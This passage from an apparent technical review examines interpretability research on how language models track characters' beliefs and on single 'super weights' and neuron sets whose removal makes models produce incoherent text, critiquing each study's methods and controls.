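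They tested step 2 by swapping the hidden states of the two drinks with those from a story that had the same sentences in reverse order. This also changed "coffee" to "beer", most reliably in layers 33 to 38. Copying just 14 of the hidden state's 8,192 dimensions was enough.

When a sentence says that Carla can observe Bob's actions, the model's answer should reflect that she saw what went into the bottle. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which neither character can see the other, and copied in the hidden states of the visibility sentences from a story in which Carla can see Bob. The answer about the bottle changed from "unknown" to the drink, but only if they copied the states in layers 10 to 23. Copying the states of the question and answer tokens instead worked only after layer 31. Copying both sets together worked from layer 10 on, including the layers in between, where neither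 set worked alone. A lookback would produce this pattern, because one copy of the reference stays in the visibility sentence and the other moves to the question, so changing only one breaks the match. Prakash and colleagues couldn't establish exactly what information this third lookback retrieves, although it seems to identify the character being watched.

The first two lookbacks have little to do with minds, since they would give the same answer if the question were what Carla had put in the cup. The restaurant stories also contain no false beliefs, because a character either knows what is in a container or doesn't. But Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism carries over to BigToM, a set of more varied stories in which characters can be wrong.

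### Beliefs, photographs and Python

In an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct tracks false beliefs. Sahin found attention heads in the model's middle layers that track whether an earlier representation, such as a belief or a photograph, still matches the world. In November, Sahin and colleagues extended the work to Python code and to a second model, Gemma 2 27B.

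Sahin and colleagues used pairs of stories to separate the signal for an outdated belief from the answer itself. In one story, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In the other, she sees the truck move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. She would look for it on Elm Avenue in both. If an attention head signals that her belief is outdated, copying its output from the first story to the second should push the model's answer towards Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in the second story. Other pairs kept the state of her knowledge the same and changed the answer.

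In the photograph version, someone takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves. In the code version, a program creates a list `b` from a list `a` and then changes `a`. The list `b` keeps the old values if the program used `b = a.copy()`, but changes along with `a` if it used `b = a`.

Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers with 40 heads each. The heads that responded to outdated beliefs were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Across all 1,920 heads, the two patterns of effects had a correlation of only 0.21. When both the belief and the answer changed, the sum of the two patterns had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured effects. The pattern for outdated beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with the one for photographs and 0.87 with the one for code.

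Sahin and colleagues then chose 22 heads that mattered for outdated beliefs. For each task, they calculated the average difference in these heads' output between outdated and current cases, and added that difference to the heads' output on other prompts. The table shows how far each difference moved the answers on each task, as a percentage of the effect of that task's own difference.

| Questions about | Difference from beliefs | Difference from photographs | Difference from code |
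|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photographs | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

The signal from photographs moved answers about beliefs slightly further than the signal from beliefs did. These heads therefore seem able to change the model's answers about Alice without a signal specific to minds. But transfer was weaker in the other rows, so the signals aren't identical, and other parts of the model could still be specific to beliefs.

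The signal works partly by redirecting attention. On false-belief stories, the retrieval heads attend mainly to the old location. After Sahin and colleagues subtracted the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories from the hidden state, the same heads attended mainly to the current location. Every story followed one of three simple templates, so the model might still use a shortcut that fails on less regular stories.

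### Removing units found by contrast

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain research to find hidden-state units that responded more strongly to 240 sentences than to 240 strings of invented words. Removing the top 1% of these units badly damaged the models' language. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When the same number of random units were removed instead, it still wrote that the fox jumps over the lazy dog. Removing only 0.125% of the units, or about 164 in a model the size of Llama 3 8B, clearly lowered scores on language tests, averaged over ten models.

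They then used belief and photograph stories to search for social units, and hard and easy sums to search for reasoning units, as Jamaa and colleagues later did. In ten instruction-tuned models, they removed the top 1% of each kind. Removing the social units hurt performance on false-belief questions more than removing random units did in four models, including Mistral 7B, but not in the other six. In three models, removing the reasoning units caused larger losses on harder mathematics problems, as expected.

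A specialized social network would be surprising if it appeared in only some models of this size, though differences in training could produce that. The evidence for it is also thin. AlKhamissi and colleagues identified the four models by their results, which inflates the statistical significance within that group. They also tested the social units only on belief stories and the reasoning units only on mathematics. When Jamaa and colleagues later tested each kind of unit on belief benchmarks, the arithmetic units mattered more.

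A model without its language units can't answer questions about beliefs or any other questions posed in words. Testing on only one task can therefore give a misleading picture of what the removed units do.

### Reading beliefs from hidden states

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's hidden states. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* showed that linear probes could predict what different characters believe, and that changing the hidden states along the directions the probes found changed the model's answers. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended this to twelve models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and added controls.

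In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The story ends with a statement about what the pitcher contains. One probe predicts whether the statement is true for a reader who knows everything, and another predicts whether it is true according to Noor.

The second prediction is harder because it depends on both whether Noor saw the swap and which milk the statement names. For the reader, "almond milk" is always true and "oat milk" always false. For Noor, "almond milk" is true only if she saw the swap, and "oat milk" only if she didn't. No weighted sum of the two facts gives the right result in all four cases, so a linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined them.

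Probes for the reader's view were almost perfect from the early layers on, and reached 95% even in the smallest model. Probes for the character's view improved only in the middle layers, reaching about 80% in Llama 2 13B and 60% in Pythia 12B. Guessing would give about 50%. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B for chat raised probe accuracy by up to 29 points.

Bortoletto and colleagues first trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and these performed at chance. This is a weak control, because shuffled labels can't be predicted for new stories whatever the hidden states contain. In a more informative control, they reduced the hidden states to a small number of main components before training. This left the probes less room to exploit accidental patterns, but they kept most of their accuracy. Neither control tests whether the probes detect beliefs specifically or any outdated information. Photograph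 stories would have helped to separate the two.

The representations of characters' beliefs were also fragile. Changes to the prompt that should make no difference could lower the probes' accuracy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the representations of the reader's view were much more stable.

Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) told models that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red. A probe on the colour words identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour belonged to Anna's belief or to reality. Yet at those words, the part of the hidden state that controlled the answer worked the same way for both. Changing it shifted answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief,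 so the selection between the two must happen elsewhere in the model.

### What false-belief tests measure

All these studies rely on false-belief questions, and researchers disagree about what a correct answer means. An early objection was that small changes to the questions could make models fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a change by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who made the bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" transparent. The character can then see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered as if she believed the label.

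Newer models also fail when the stories are hard enough. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study that searched for difficult combinations of characters entering, leaving, talking and moving things. On the stories it selected, GPT-4o answered 9% correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered none correctly. Because the study looked for stories that models get wrong, these figures don't show how well models do on typical stories.

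In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters on 192 short passages. In each passage, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it while the first is either present or absent. Only 14 models clearly responded to whether the first character was present. The best model got 74.5% right and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. In the experiments by Steele and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on a simpler task about who had seen what.

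Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, 2026) gave the same passages to 17 open-weight models and found that a single verb had a large effect. Half the passages end by saying that the character *thinks* the object is in some place, and half that the character *goes* to get it from there. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for OLMo 2, a fully open model family, at the end of pretraining. Each total is the sum of the scores for false and true beliefs. As with Wu and colleagues' stories, a model that ignored what the character had seen could total more than 100 only by chance.

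| Model | "Thinks": false belief | "Thinks": true belief | Total | "Goes": false belief | "Goes": true belief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 29.2 | 75.0 | 104.2 | 25.0 | 77.1 | 102.1 |
| 7B | 56.2 | 68.8 | 125.0 | 4.2 | 100.0 | 104.2 |
| 13B | 93.8 | 18.8 | 112.6 | 54.2 | 89.6 | 143.8 |
| 32B | 97.9 | 35.4 | 133.3 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 158.3 |

With the word "thinks", the 13B model names the old location in nearly all false-belief cases, but also in most cases where the character watched the move. A test that used only false beliefs and this wording would therefore make the model's theory of mind look near-perfect. The model's total score is higher with "goes", so the mental-state verb makes it less responsive to what the character saw.

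Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models learn this from ordinary usage. People tend to write "Alex thinks" when Alex may be wrong, and "Alex knows" otherwise. Trott and colleagues found a similar bias in people. To test the explanation, Kouwenhoven and colleagues calculated the average difference in hidden states between the two wordings in the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B. Adding this difference to passages with "goes" improved the model's answers about false beliefs and worsened those about true ones.

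A change inside a model can therefore raise or lower its false-belief score by making it more or less likely to treat someone as mistaken. This seems to have happened in some of Wu and colleagues' damaged models.

### Why damaged attention would hurt belief questions

The lookback mechanism offers a simple explanation for Wu and colleagues' results. To answer the question about Carla's cup, the model has to attend to "coffee" rather than "beer". Because softmax magnifies differences between scores, even modest damage to the queries or keys could send much of the attention to the wrong word.

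The same damage would also affect the model's performance on true-belief stories, which require it to pick one of two places too. This would be consistent with the loss of passkey retrieval in Jin and colleagues' experiment. The damage might not raise perplexity much, because predicting most tokens in a text doesn't require choosing between two similar words from several sentences earlier.

Damage could also leave a model unable to locate information in a story even if its rotary position encoding still worked perfectly. Prakash and colleagues' ordering IDs record which character or object came first, but they are part of the hidden state, and attention finds them by matching content.

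This is an inference, because none of these teams traced lookbacks in a model with overwritten weights. Most of the weights that Wu and colleagues overwrote in Llama 3 8B were in the feed-forward matrices. Damage there could still disrupt a lookback by corrupting the hidden states that the model uses to compute queries and keys, but it could also disrupt many other computations.

### The case for belief-specific parts

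The best evidence for something more specific comes from Steele and colleagues, who studied the hidden state at the end of a question about Anna's cup. A small part of it, which they call a router, determines whether the model reports her belief or reality. When they removed the belief router from OLMo 2 7B, its accuracy on questions about what a character believes fell from 95.6% to zero. Removing eight random dimensions had almost no effect. Questions about reality depend on a separate router, and neither router could replace more than 28% of the other's function. Damage to a few weights that feed the belief router could, in principle, stop the model from answering questions about beliefs correctly while leaving most other abilities intact.

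Results on other material don't rule this out. Sahin and colleagues measured patterns of effects for beliefs and for photographs that have a correlation of 0.76, so each accounts for only 58% of the variation in the other. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters, and larger models may be more specialized.

But the router selects a belief that the text has already stated, so these experiments don't show that it infers what Anna believes. In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues report that models also use a shared router for other departures from present reality, such as fiction, counterfactuals and the past. If so, the router separates what is actually the case from what is said to be the case in some other frame, and belief is one of several such frames.

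Breaking the belief router should also make false-belief scores fall sharply while true-belief scores change little. In Steele and colleagues' experiment, models without the router tended to report reality instead of the character's belief, which is wrong in a false-belief story but right when the character knows the truth. Llama 3 8B came close to this pattern in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but in most of their models true-belief scores fell further, which a broken belief router can't explain.

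## Single weights whose removal stops coherent text

Wu and colleagues overwrote up to 209,000 weights in Llama 3 8B, and the model still wrote fluently. But some other weights matter so much that changing just one can make a model with billions of parameters produce nonsense. The damage isn't limited to questions about beliefs, but it is easier to trace than the effects of thousands of changes at once.

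### The core linguistic region

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, trained two Llama 2 models further on text in six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They reasoned that all languages share some basic rules, so the weights that encode those rules should barely move. They therefore looked for the weights that had changed least in all six cases, as a percentage of their original values. Perturbing the 1% of weights that had changed least in the 7B model raised perplexity on Chinese text to about 71,000, while perturbing a random 1% left it at 6.8. Perturbing the 3% that had changed least ruined the model's predictions in all 30 languages tested.

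This way of choosing weights probably favours large ones, because common training methods move most weights by roughly similar amounts. A step of 0.001 is 10% of a weight of 0.01 but only 0.5% of a weight of 0.2. If so, the random control changed mostly much smaller weights, and it can't show whether the damage came from the weights' role in language or just their size.

The sensitive weights cluster in a few dimensions, or entries, of the hidden state. In the 13B model, dimensions 2100 and 4743 mattered far more than the other 5,118. Zhao and colleagues then tried changing one weight attached to dimension 2100. Before its attention part, each layer normalizes the hidden state h, dividing every entry by the root mean square of all entries and multiplying it by a learned weight:

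normalized hᵢ = wᵢ · hᵢ / √(mean of h²)

The table shows the effect of changing one of these normalization weights, with layers numbered from 0.

| Change to Llama 2 13B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 5.865 |
| Layer 1, dimension 2100, reset to 1 | 83,224 |
| Layer 1, dimension 2100, multiplied by 10 | 4,363 |
| Layer 0, dimension 2100, reset to 1 | 5.866 |
| Layer 1, dimension 2800, reset to 1 | 5.860 |
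| Layer 1, dimension 4200, reset to 1 | 5.858 |

Even quadrupling the weight raised perplexity to 258. Asked where Fudan University is, the model wrote "Tertian, ancis located tet tet".

Resetting the weight to 1 was probably a large change, though Zhao and colleagues call it a slight modification. Quadrupling the weight did less damage than multiplying it by 10, and resetting it to 1 did the most. The reset therefore presumably raised it more than tenfold, which would put its trained value below 0.1. If so, training had kept this entry small on its way into attention, and the reset undid that. Changing the weight also has the same effect as scaling a whole column in each of the query, key and value matrices, or 15,360 weights in total. The experiment shows that amplifying one entry can wreck the model, but not that the weight stores any rules of language.

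A second study, *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), ranked weights by the size of weight times gradient, which estimates the effect of deleting them. Removing the weights tied to the top-ranked dimension across the 13B model, at least a million of them, raised perplexity to 5,218. With the two outlier dimensions, 2100 and 4743, left intact, removing one dimension raised perplexity only to 11, but removing ten raised it to about 514,000. The model is therefore exceptionally sensitive to losing those two dimensions, but it needs others too.

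Zhang and colleagues also made masks for single languages, which is closer to the comparison missing from Wu and colleagues' study. For Russian, they took the top 1% of weights and excluded any that also ranked at the top for one of the other five languages. Removing the remaining Russian-only weights raised the 7B model's perplexity from 12.1 to 28.9 on Russian and from 9.4 to 18.1 on Ukrainian, but by less than 9% on nine other languages. Masks for the other languages gave similar results, so the damage is selective. But Russian and Ukrainian share most of their alphabet and much of their grammar, and the model could be using these weights for either one. Results for Polish, a Slavic language written in Latin letters, would help distinguish these possibilities.

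Their exam results are harder to interpret. Removing the Arabic mask cut accuracy on Arabic multiple-choice questions from 25.6% to 1.5%. However, the researchers had left out all questions whose answer was A, and the damaged model had become much more likely to answer A. The undamaged model's score was also close to chance.

### Finding a super weight

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024, revised July 2025), Yu, Wang and colleagues identified single weights whose removal makes a model's text incoherent. They call these super weights. All those they found are in the down matrix of a feed-forward part, mostly in an early layer.

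The gate and up matrices turn the hidden state into a longer intermediate vector x, and the down matrix W turns that back into a vector y of the original length:

yⱼ = Σₖ Wⱼₖ xₖ

If one weight and the input entry it multiplies are both unusually large, their product dominates the sum that produces an output entry. The input and output then each have a spike. The position of the input spike gives the weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row. In Llama 7B, the spikes appear in layer 2, at input entry 7003 and output entry 3968, so the candidate is the weight in row 3968 and column 7003.

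The search uses one prompt and no gradients. Yu and colleagues then set the weight they had found to zero and repeated the search until the largest activations had shrunk. Most of the models they examined have no more than three super weights, though Microsoft's Phi-3-mini has six. In the instruction-tuned models they checked, the super weights are in the same places as in the base models.

The table shows what happened to Llama 7B. Accuracy is the average over seven tests of language, science and common sense.

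| Llama 7B | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, web pages | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.1 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.2 |
| Super weight removed | 1,211 | 764 | 35.1 |
| Super weight removed, massive activation restored | 721 | 476 | 50.1 |

Removing the super weight raised the average loss on Wikipedia text by 5.4, about 77 times as much as removing the 7,000 other weights together. Some of those weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone can't explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues' random control could not rule that explanation out. The super weight differs from the others in that it multiplies a large input.

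The damaged model's average accuracy was close to the score expected from guessing, about 29%, and Yu and colleagues describe it as guessing. But the model still answered 39.6% of the questions correctly in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

### How one product becomes a massive activation

The large product becomes a massive activation in the first token's hidden state. Later layers add comparatively little to it, so it keeps almost the same value through most of the model. Removing the super weight in Llama 7B cut this activation by 75%.

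Other researchers found the same locations by different methods. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* traces the massive activation in Llama 2 7B to neuron 7890 in layer 1. A neuron here is one entry of the intermediate vector together with the weights attached to it. This neuron writes mainly to dimension 2533 of the hidden state, and Yu and colleagues found the model's super weight at row 2533, column 7890 in the same layer. Zhang and colleagues identified dimension 2533 as one of the model's two outlier dimensions. They also identified dimension 4743, which the super weight in the 13B model writes to.

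The input to the super weight is so large because of how the feed-forward part multiplies. Each neuron computes one number with its gate weights and another with its up weights, passes the first through a simple function, and multiplies the two. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the function leaves the first token's numbers nearly unchanged in the layer where the massive activation arises. In the neurons responsible, the gate and up weights also point in almost the same direction. The two numbers are therefore nearly proportional, and multiplying them is much like squaring one of them:

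output to dimension k ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

Here h is the normalized hidden state, s is a direction set by the weights, and λₖ is how strongly dimension k amplifies the result. If one token's product with s is ten times another's, its output is a hundred times as large. Attention transforms the first token the same way in every text, and in trained models this turns the token's hidden state towards s. Few other tokens align with s, though full stops and line breaks sometimes do.

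Normalization also contributes to massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these activations appear abruptly in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. The normalization before that layer's feed-forward part amplifies the first token more than the others, and the feed-forward part then amplifies it much further. Attention sinks appear in the next layer.

The next layer's normalization links the massive activation to sinks. It divides the hidden state by a number that depends almost entirely on the massive activation, so all the other entries shrink to nearly zero. In Llama 2 7B, entry 2533 of the normalized first token is about 260 times the average size of an entry. First tokens with quite different meanings therefore end up with almost the same normalized vector and almost the same key. The first token becomes a sink in heads where the queries of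 later tokens align with that key.

### Stopwords and the restored activation

When Yu and colleagues removed super weights, models gave more probability to stopwords (in their usage, very common words and punctuation marks). In Llama 7B, averaged over 500 prompts, the probability doubled for "the", rose fivefold for a full stop and rose tenfold for a comma. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. After the removal, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress stopwords.

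Removing these weights makes stopwords more likely, but suppressing stopwords may not be a separate function of the weights. A model that can no longer use its context may fall back on words that are common in any text, whatever caused the damage. To check this, researchers could damage other parts of the model until the loss rose by the same amount, then see whether stopwords became equally likely.

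Yu and colleagues also tested whether the super weight works through the massive activation. They left the weight at zero but restored the activation in the layer where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, which they describe as recovering about 42% of the lost quality.

That figure looks too high. Two of the seven scores behind it, 56.93% on HellaSwag and 70.01% on Winogrande, match the undamaged model's scores to two decimal places. Such a match is hard to believe for a model with a perplexity of 721, and may be a copying error. The recovery is about 31% without those two tests. It is about 10% when measured by average loss.

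Most of the damage therefore seems to come from something other than the loss of this one activation. The super weight acts on every token, and restoring one activation wouldn't bring back any others the weight helped create at full stops or line breaks.

### The disagreement over attention sinks

When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight, the quality of the text collapsed but the attention sinks persisted, which suggests that losing the sinks did not cause the collapse. They had expected the sinks to disappear too. Sun et al., in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that massive activations concentrate attention on the tokens that have them. In another model, described below, removing the source of the massive activations did collapse the sinks.

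Normalization could account for part of this disagreement. In an invented example, the massive entry is 1,000 and the rest of the hidden state has a length of 100, so the massive entry makes up 99% of the squared length. Cutting it by 75%, as in Llama 7B, leaves it at 250, and it still makes up 86% of the squared length. After normalization, the vector would point in much the same direction, and so would the key. A sink could therefore survive a large cut in the activation but disappear if the activation were removed completely.

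Models can also learn to form attention sinks without massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tests this with seven-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The table compares normalization methods. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each part of a layer | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
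| Also after each part | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| Also after each part, with only queries and keys normalized on input | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| Replaced by a function applied to each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |

Normalizing the output of each part stops extreme values from building up. The models with much smaller activations predict text as well as the standard one and have about as many attention sinks or more. A language model therefore doesn't need massive activations to be good at language, even though a model that developed them during training may fail when it loses them.

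*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) suggests how both sides could be right. It argues that sinks limit how much attention mixes information among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the rest. With massive activations fully suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector could bring the sinks back. If this account is correct, removing a super weight could harm a model by letting unwanted information from the first token spread, even if the sink survived. Neither possibility depends on whether rotary encoding helps to form the sink.

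### The 2026 replication

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the removal in five models, using weight locations from Yu and colleagues. Winogrande questions have two options, so guessing gets about 50% right.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy (%) | Winogrande (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 | 61.6 → 49.3 |
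| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 | 67.5 → 62.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 | 73.5 → 51.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 | 75.3 → 49.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 | 73.9 → 48.2 |

Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and about 4,400-fold in OLMo-7B. Yet OLMo-7B still answered most of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, so a model can evidently keep much of its ability to recognize a right answer after it has become useless at predicting text. The test only compares how probable the model finds each of the given answers, without requiring it to write anything. If damage makes all four answers a thousand times less likely, their order stays the same. The replication also removed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues had found in OLMo-7B, which may have left it less damaged.

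Wu and colleagues also used Llama 3 8B, and perplexity rose only to 7.46 in their experiment, so their mask can't have contained all three of these weights. They presumably removed at least one from the mask when they subtracted the weights that mattered most for web text.

Subramanian and colleagues also report that some language models have no super weights, but their evidence doesn't show this. In five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, they removed the two largest weights they had found in the down matrices and saw no effect. Yu and colleagues had already shown that large weights usually aren't super weights. Running the search for matching spikes on these five models would settle whether they have any super weights.

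Another result suggests that Llama 3.1 8B may be sturdier. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) removed the dimension with the largest activations from the model's hidden state, and its score on school mathematics fell only from 83% to 79%. This isn't conclusive, because they ranked dimensions by averages over many tokens, which could miss one that is huge only at the first token. The same procedure reduced LLaDA-8B's score from 83% to zero. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Its dominant dimension is large at every token, and without it the model answered a question about buying glasses by repeating the word "buy".

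### Training only the important weights

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether training only the "super weights" would be an efficient way to adapt a model to a new task, and found that it ruined performance. They trained between 100 and 8,192 of these weights in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on ARC-Easy questions and froze everything else. Both models' scores fell to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Also training the neighbouring entries in each matrix didn't help. Training 4,096 randomly chosen entries of OLMo-1B's down matrices instead raised its score from 60.7% to 64.2%.

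They conclude that important weights can't be trained in isolation. But the experiment used the largest weights in the model, most of which weren't super weights as defined by Yu and colleagues, who list only two for OLMo-1B. The comparison with random weights is also based on a single training run.

The learning rate could explain the failure. Subramanian and colleagues used the same rate for all their training, although in their own analysis the curvature is far higher at super weights than at other weights. The models might have improved with a lower rate, in which case the experiment would show only that these weights need more careful training.

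### Super experts

Like Jamba, many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of the small networks, or experts, in a feed-forward part. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025; ICLR 2026) reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made the model write repetitive, uninformative text. The same experts were critical in the base version and in two versions with further training.

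These super experts create the model's massive activations, and removing them collapsed its attention sinks. Mathematical reasoning suffered particularly, but this doesn't show that the experts specialize in mathematics, because a long calculation gives a damaged model more chances to go wrong than a short answer does. But the model could still reason coherently after the removal of experts with extreme outputs in the last layer. An activation that first appears in that layer has no later attention step to affect.

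In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a blog post for the company Ceramic, Wesel (2025) searched four mixture-of-experts models for super weights. All four had matching spikes, but removing the weights behind them stopped coherent text only in Qwen3-MoE. Its three super weights were in the same three super experts. Removing a single weight from each expert, rather than the whole expert, was apparently enough to reproduce the failure.

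The damaged Qwen3-MoE still scored above chance on MMLU, for the same reason as OLMo-7B on ARC-Easy. It often wrote nothing at ordinary settings, because removing the weights had made it more likely to end its message immediately. Wesel therefore sampled its output at a temperature of 2, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, and got strings of asterisks and repeated words, though the high temperature may have caused some of that incoherence.

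Removing the weights also reduced attention on the first token, in contrast to what Yu and colleagues found in Llama 7B. Wesel suggests that the relationship between super weights and attention sinks depends on the architecture.

Wesel attributes the difference between the models to how training balances tokens among experts. Most of the models are trained to spread tokens evenly within each small batch of text. Qwen3 balances them over a much larger batch, which allows experts to specialize more and could make one of them indispensable. No one has tested this explanation by training models that differ only in this respect. The search may also have missed super weights in the other three models, since some of their spikes remained after Wesel removed every candidate.

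### When every ability fails together

When a model can't produce a sentence, its failures don't show which ability the damaged weights serve. Zhao and colleagues called their region linguistic because they measured its importance by how well the model predicted text, but the damaged model couldn't have written out a sum either.

Zhang and colleagues provide a better test of whether damaged weights contain an ability. They set the top-ranked 1% of the weights in Llama 2 7B to zero, which raised its perplexity on English text from about 14 to more than 4 million. After they trained the damaged model on 2,000 samples of Chinese text, its perplexity on English returned to 14.4. The model can't have learned English from so little Chinese, so nearly all of its knowledge of English must have survived in the other 99% of the weights. The model needed the missing weights to use that knowledge, but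 brief training could restore their function.

When the researchers kept the removed weights at zero during training, perplexity on Chinese recovered slowly, reaching 6.2 after 200,000 samples, while perplexity on English stayed above 5,000. The results fit their interpretation that the region supports all languages, but whatever it supplies must be simple enough to recover from 2,000 samples. A suitable scale for the hidden state or a stable default for attention would fit that description better than stored knowledge of grammar.

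Smaller changes to a super weight could reveal a role that deleting it would hide. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that slightly enlarging them raised average accuracy in Llama 7B from 70.1% to 70.5%. They picked the best factor on the same tests, so the gain may be inflated. Researchers could instead shrink a super weight in small steps and record the order in which abilities fail, then repeat the test with random noise added to all the weights. If the order were the same, the weight would probably support the model as a whole. If belief questions failed much earlier than they do under noise, that would be evidence that the weight has a more specific role.

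## Collapse from a few weights per million or a few neurons

Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for spikes around the down matrices, so their search could only find weights of that kind. Other teams ranked weights or neurons differently and also found small sets whose removal ruins a model. These sets lie in different places, so a set's location may depend on the search method as much as on the model.

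### Weight times gradient

Datta and colleagues rank each weight by its weight-adjusted gradient, or WAG:

WAG = −w · g

Here w is the weight and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Ranking weights by the product identifies some that other rankings miss. Suppose weight A has a value of 0.001 and a gradient of 5, weight B has a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.001, and weight C has 0.5 for both. A has the largest gradient and B is the largest weight, but C has the largest product, at 0.25 compared with 0.005 for A and 0.002 for B.

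Apart from its sign, the score is the slope of the loss along u, the logarithm of the weight's size, because a small increase in u changes w by w times that increase. If each weight changes by a small fraction ε of its value, the loss changes by about

ΔL ≈ −Σ εᵢ · WAGᵢ

Datta and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B on two sets of coding problems, on school mathematics and on choosing the likely continuation of a scene. They first trained the models on similar material. For each task, they calculated the scores, ranked the attention and feed-forward weights together, and set the weights with the most extreme scores to zero. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought accuracy close to zero on most of the tests. Removing the same number of weights chosen by size or gradient alone did not consistently cause collapse. The published comparison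 does not include randomly chosen weights, but size and gradient are harder baselines to beat.

After losing 4,000 weights, Qwen3-4B could no longer write a short function to calculate the mean absolute deviation of a list. Depending on the mask, it repeated empty comment marks, the function's heading or a single sentence of explanation.

In another problem, Greg finds $20 while walking with his three younger siblings, and they split it equally. The undamaged model gave the right answer, $5. Removing the 8,000 highest-scoring weights made the model repeat "1", and removing the 8,000 with the largest absolute scores made it repeat "Greg". After the 8,000 lowest-scoring weights were removed, it wrote a fluent solution that left Greg out, divided the money by three and gave 6 as the final answer. The model still solved both problems when the removed weights were chosen by size or gradient alone.

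The fluent wrong answer is only weak evidence that the lowest-scoring weights serve reasoning rather than language, because it is a single example and small undamaged models make similar mistakes. When Datta and colleagues built the same kind of mask from coding problems, it produced the empty comment marks with only half as many weights.

### What the small-change formula predicts

Setting a weight to zero is a relative change of −1. Putting ε = −1 into the formula gives

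ΔL ≈ Σ WAGᵢ

Removing the highest-scoring weights should therefore raise the loss, and removing the lowest-scoring ones, whose scores are strongly negative, should lower it. But both masks caused collapse. Datta and colleagues report accuracy, not loss, but a model that writes only empty comment marks has probably not become better at predicting correct code.

They also prove that the most harmful small relative change shrinks the weights with positive scores and enlarges those with negative scores, so removing the lowest-scoring weights goes in the opposite direction. The theorems hold for small changes but don't explain why removing these weights ruins the model.

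Curvature is a more promising explanation. If the squared gradient from a single example is used to approximate the curvature, the saliency of Le Cun and colleagues becomes ½(wg)². Squaring removes the sign, so weights at both extremes get a high saliency. This estimate is also unreliable for a change as large as a deletion, but it predicts harm from both masks. Shrinking the same weights by 1% would test the original formula, which predicts that the loss will rise for one mask and fall for the other.

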